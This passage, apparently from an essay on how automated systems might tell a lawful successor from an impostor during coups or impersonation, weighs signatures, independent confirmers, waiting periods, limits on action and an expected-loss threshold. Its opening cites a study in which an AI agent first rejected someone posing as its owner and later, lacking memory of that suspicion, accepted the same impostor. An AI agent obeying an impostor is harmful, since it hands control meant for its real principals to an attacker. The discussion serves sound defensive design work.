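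*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that detected that someone was posing as its owner and refused to cooperate. In another setting, where it had no record of its earlier suspicion, the agent accepted the same impostor. The paper adds that agents working across several services often lack any stable marker of identity. A good memory would have helped this agent, whose real owner had not changed, but it would help less after a coup, when the true successor may be someone the system has never dealt with.

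### Signatures, witnesses and delay

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Langerhans was asking for the paper equivalent of such a signature. If the payments system ignored every unsigned order, a forged video or an impressive uniform would not be enough to trigger a payment.

Signatures also make the other checks more useful. If signatures eliminated all but 900 of the 999,900 false reports and kept every genuine one, one in ten of the remaining reports would be genuine, and one more check would again raise that share to 92 percent.

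A thief who has the signing key passes a signature check every time, and a usurper may have obtained the key lawfully. A president who illegally dissolves parliament can still sign with the same key as the day before. The lawful successor may not have it, just as Arm China's board did not have the company's seal. A ministry could split the key among five officials so that any three of them can sign. This makes theft harder, but it also lets any three of them block a lawful successor by refusing to sign.

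To avoid depending on a single secret, the system could require the clerk of parliament, the registry of the highest court and the central bank each to confirm independently that the minister has changed. It would then be relying on a recent fact from sources it trusts, as a blockchain node does after being offline. Those sources must be hard to capture together, but in many capitals one battalion could occupy all three buildings in a morning. A confirmer abroad is safer from the battalion but may have its own preferred candidate. If all the confirmers must agree, plotters can block a lawful successor by capturing only one.

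A waiting period takes no work to set up and defeats any faked break in authority that the real officeholder is free to deny. However, real events may move faster than the waiting period allows. In Peru in 2022, Castillo announced his plan, lost office and was under arrest within an afternoon. A system that waited two days before accepting his vice president would have spent that time obeying either the arrested president's ministers or nobody. A waiting period therefore needs a rule about who gives instructions in the meantime. Leaving the existing principal in charge denies a saboteur the easiest way to switch the system off, but it helps a president who is himself the usurper.

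Another defense limits what the system may do while a claim is unresolved. It could keep paying pensions but refuse to send large sums abroad, delete records or replace signing keys. This also weakens the motive for faking a break, because a successful impostor gets little that he can keep. But the same limits would hamper a lawful government in an emergency. An invader could fake a dispute to trigger them and stop a purchase of ammunition. Inaction can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a hospital runs out of oxygen because its supplier has not been paid.

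### Obeying an impostor or ignoring a successor

How much proof the system should demand depends on what the claimant wants it to do. Suppose that obeying an impostor would cause a loss *L*, ignoring a lawful successor would cause a loss *D*, and the claimant is lawful with probability *p*. Obeying has the lower expected loss if *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose a woman claiming to be the new finance minister orders the system to move $500 million of reserves abroad. If she is an impostor, obeying loses the country the money. If she is the minister, refusing costs the country perhaps $10 million in late-payment penalties. The system should therefore obey only if it is at least 98 percent sure that she is the minister. In the table, it takes three independent checks to reach that level.

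Now suppose she asks only for a two-day stop on large transfers, saying that the former minister is looting the treasury. If she is lying, the stop costs $10 million. If she is telling the truth and the system ignores her, the country loses $500 million. The threshold for acting drops to about a 2 percent chance that she is telling the truth, so the system should stop the transfers even though she is probably lying.

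Stopping whenever a claim has at least a 2 percent chance of being true is sensible for a single request but dangerous as a standing rule. As many as 49 stops in 50 could be responses to false claims, and a saboteur could submit a new claim every two days. The system would have to demand more evidence for each further stop.

Accepting an impostor is also harder to correct than wrongly ignoring a lawful successor. The successor can come back with better proof, but the impostor can replace the keys and shut out anyone who might expose him. This is a good reason to require more proof for a change of principal than for a pause in payments.

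The argument is weaker during a real coup, since the successor may not get another chance. If the system pays the usurper's troops while it waits for her to prove her title, she may lose before she can. Acting on a false report can also make it true. If the system stops paying the presidential guard because of a false report that the president has fled, the guards may leave, and he may then have to flee.
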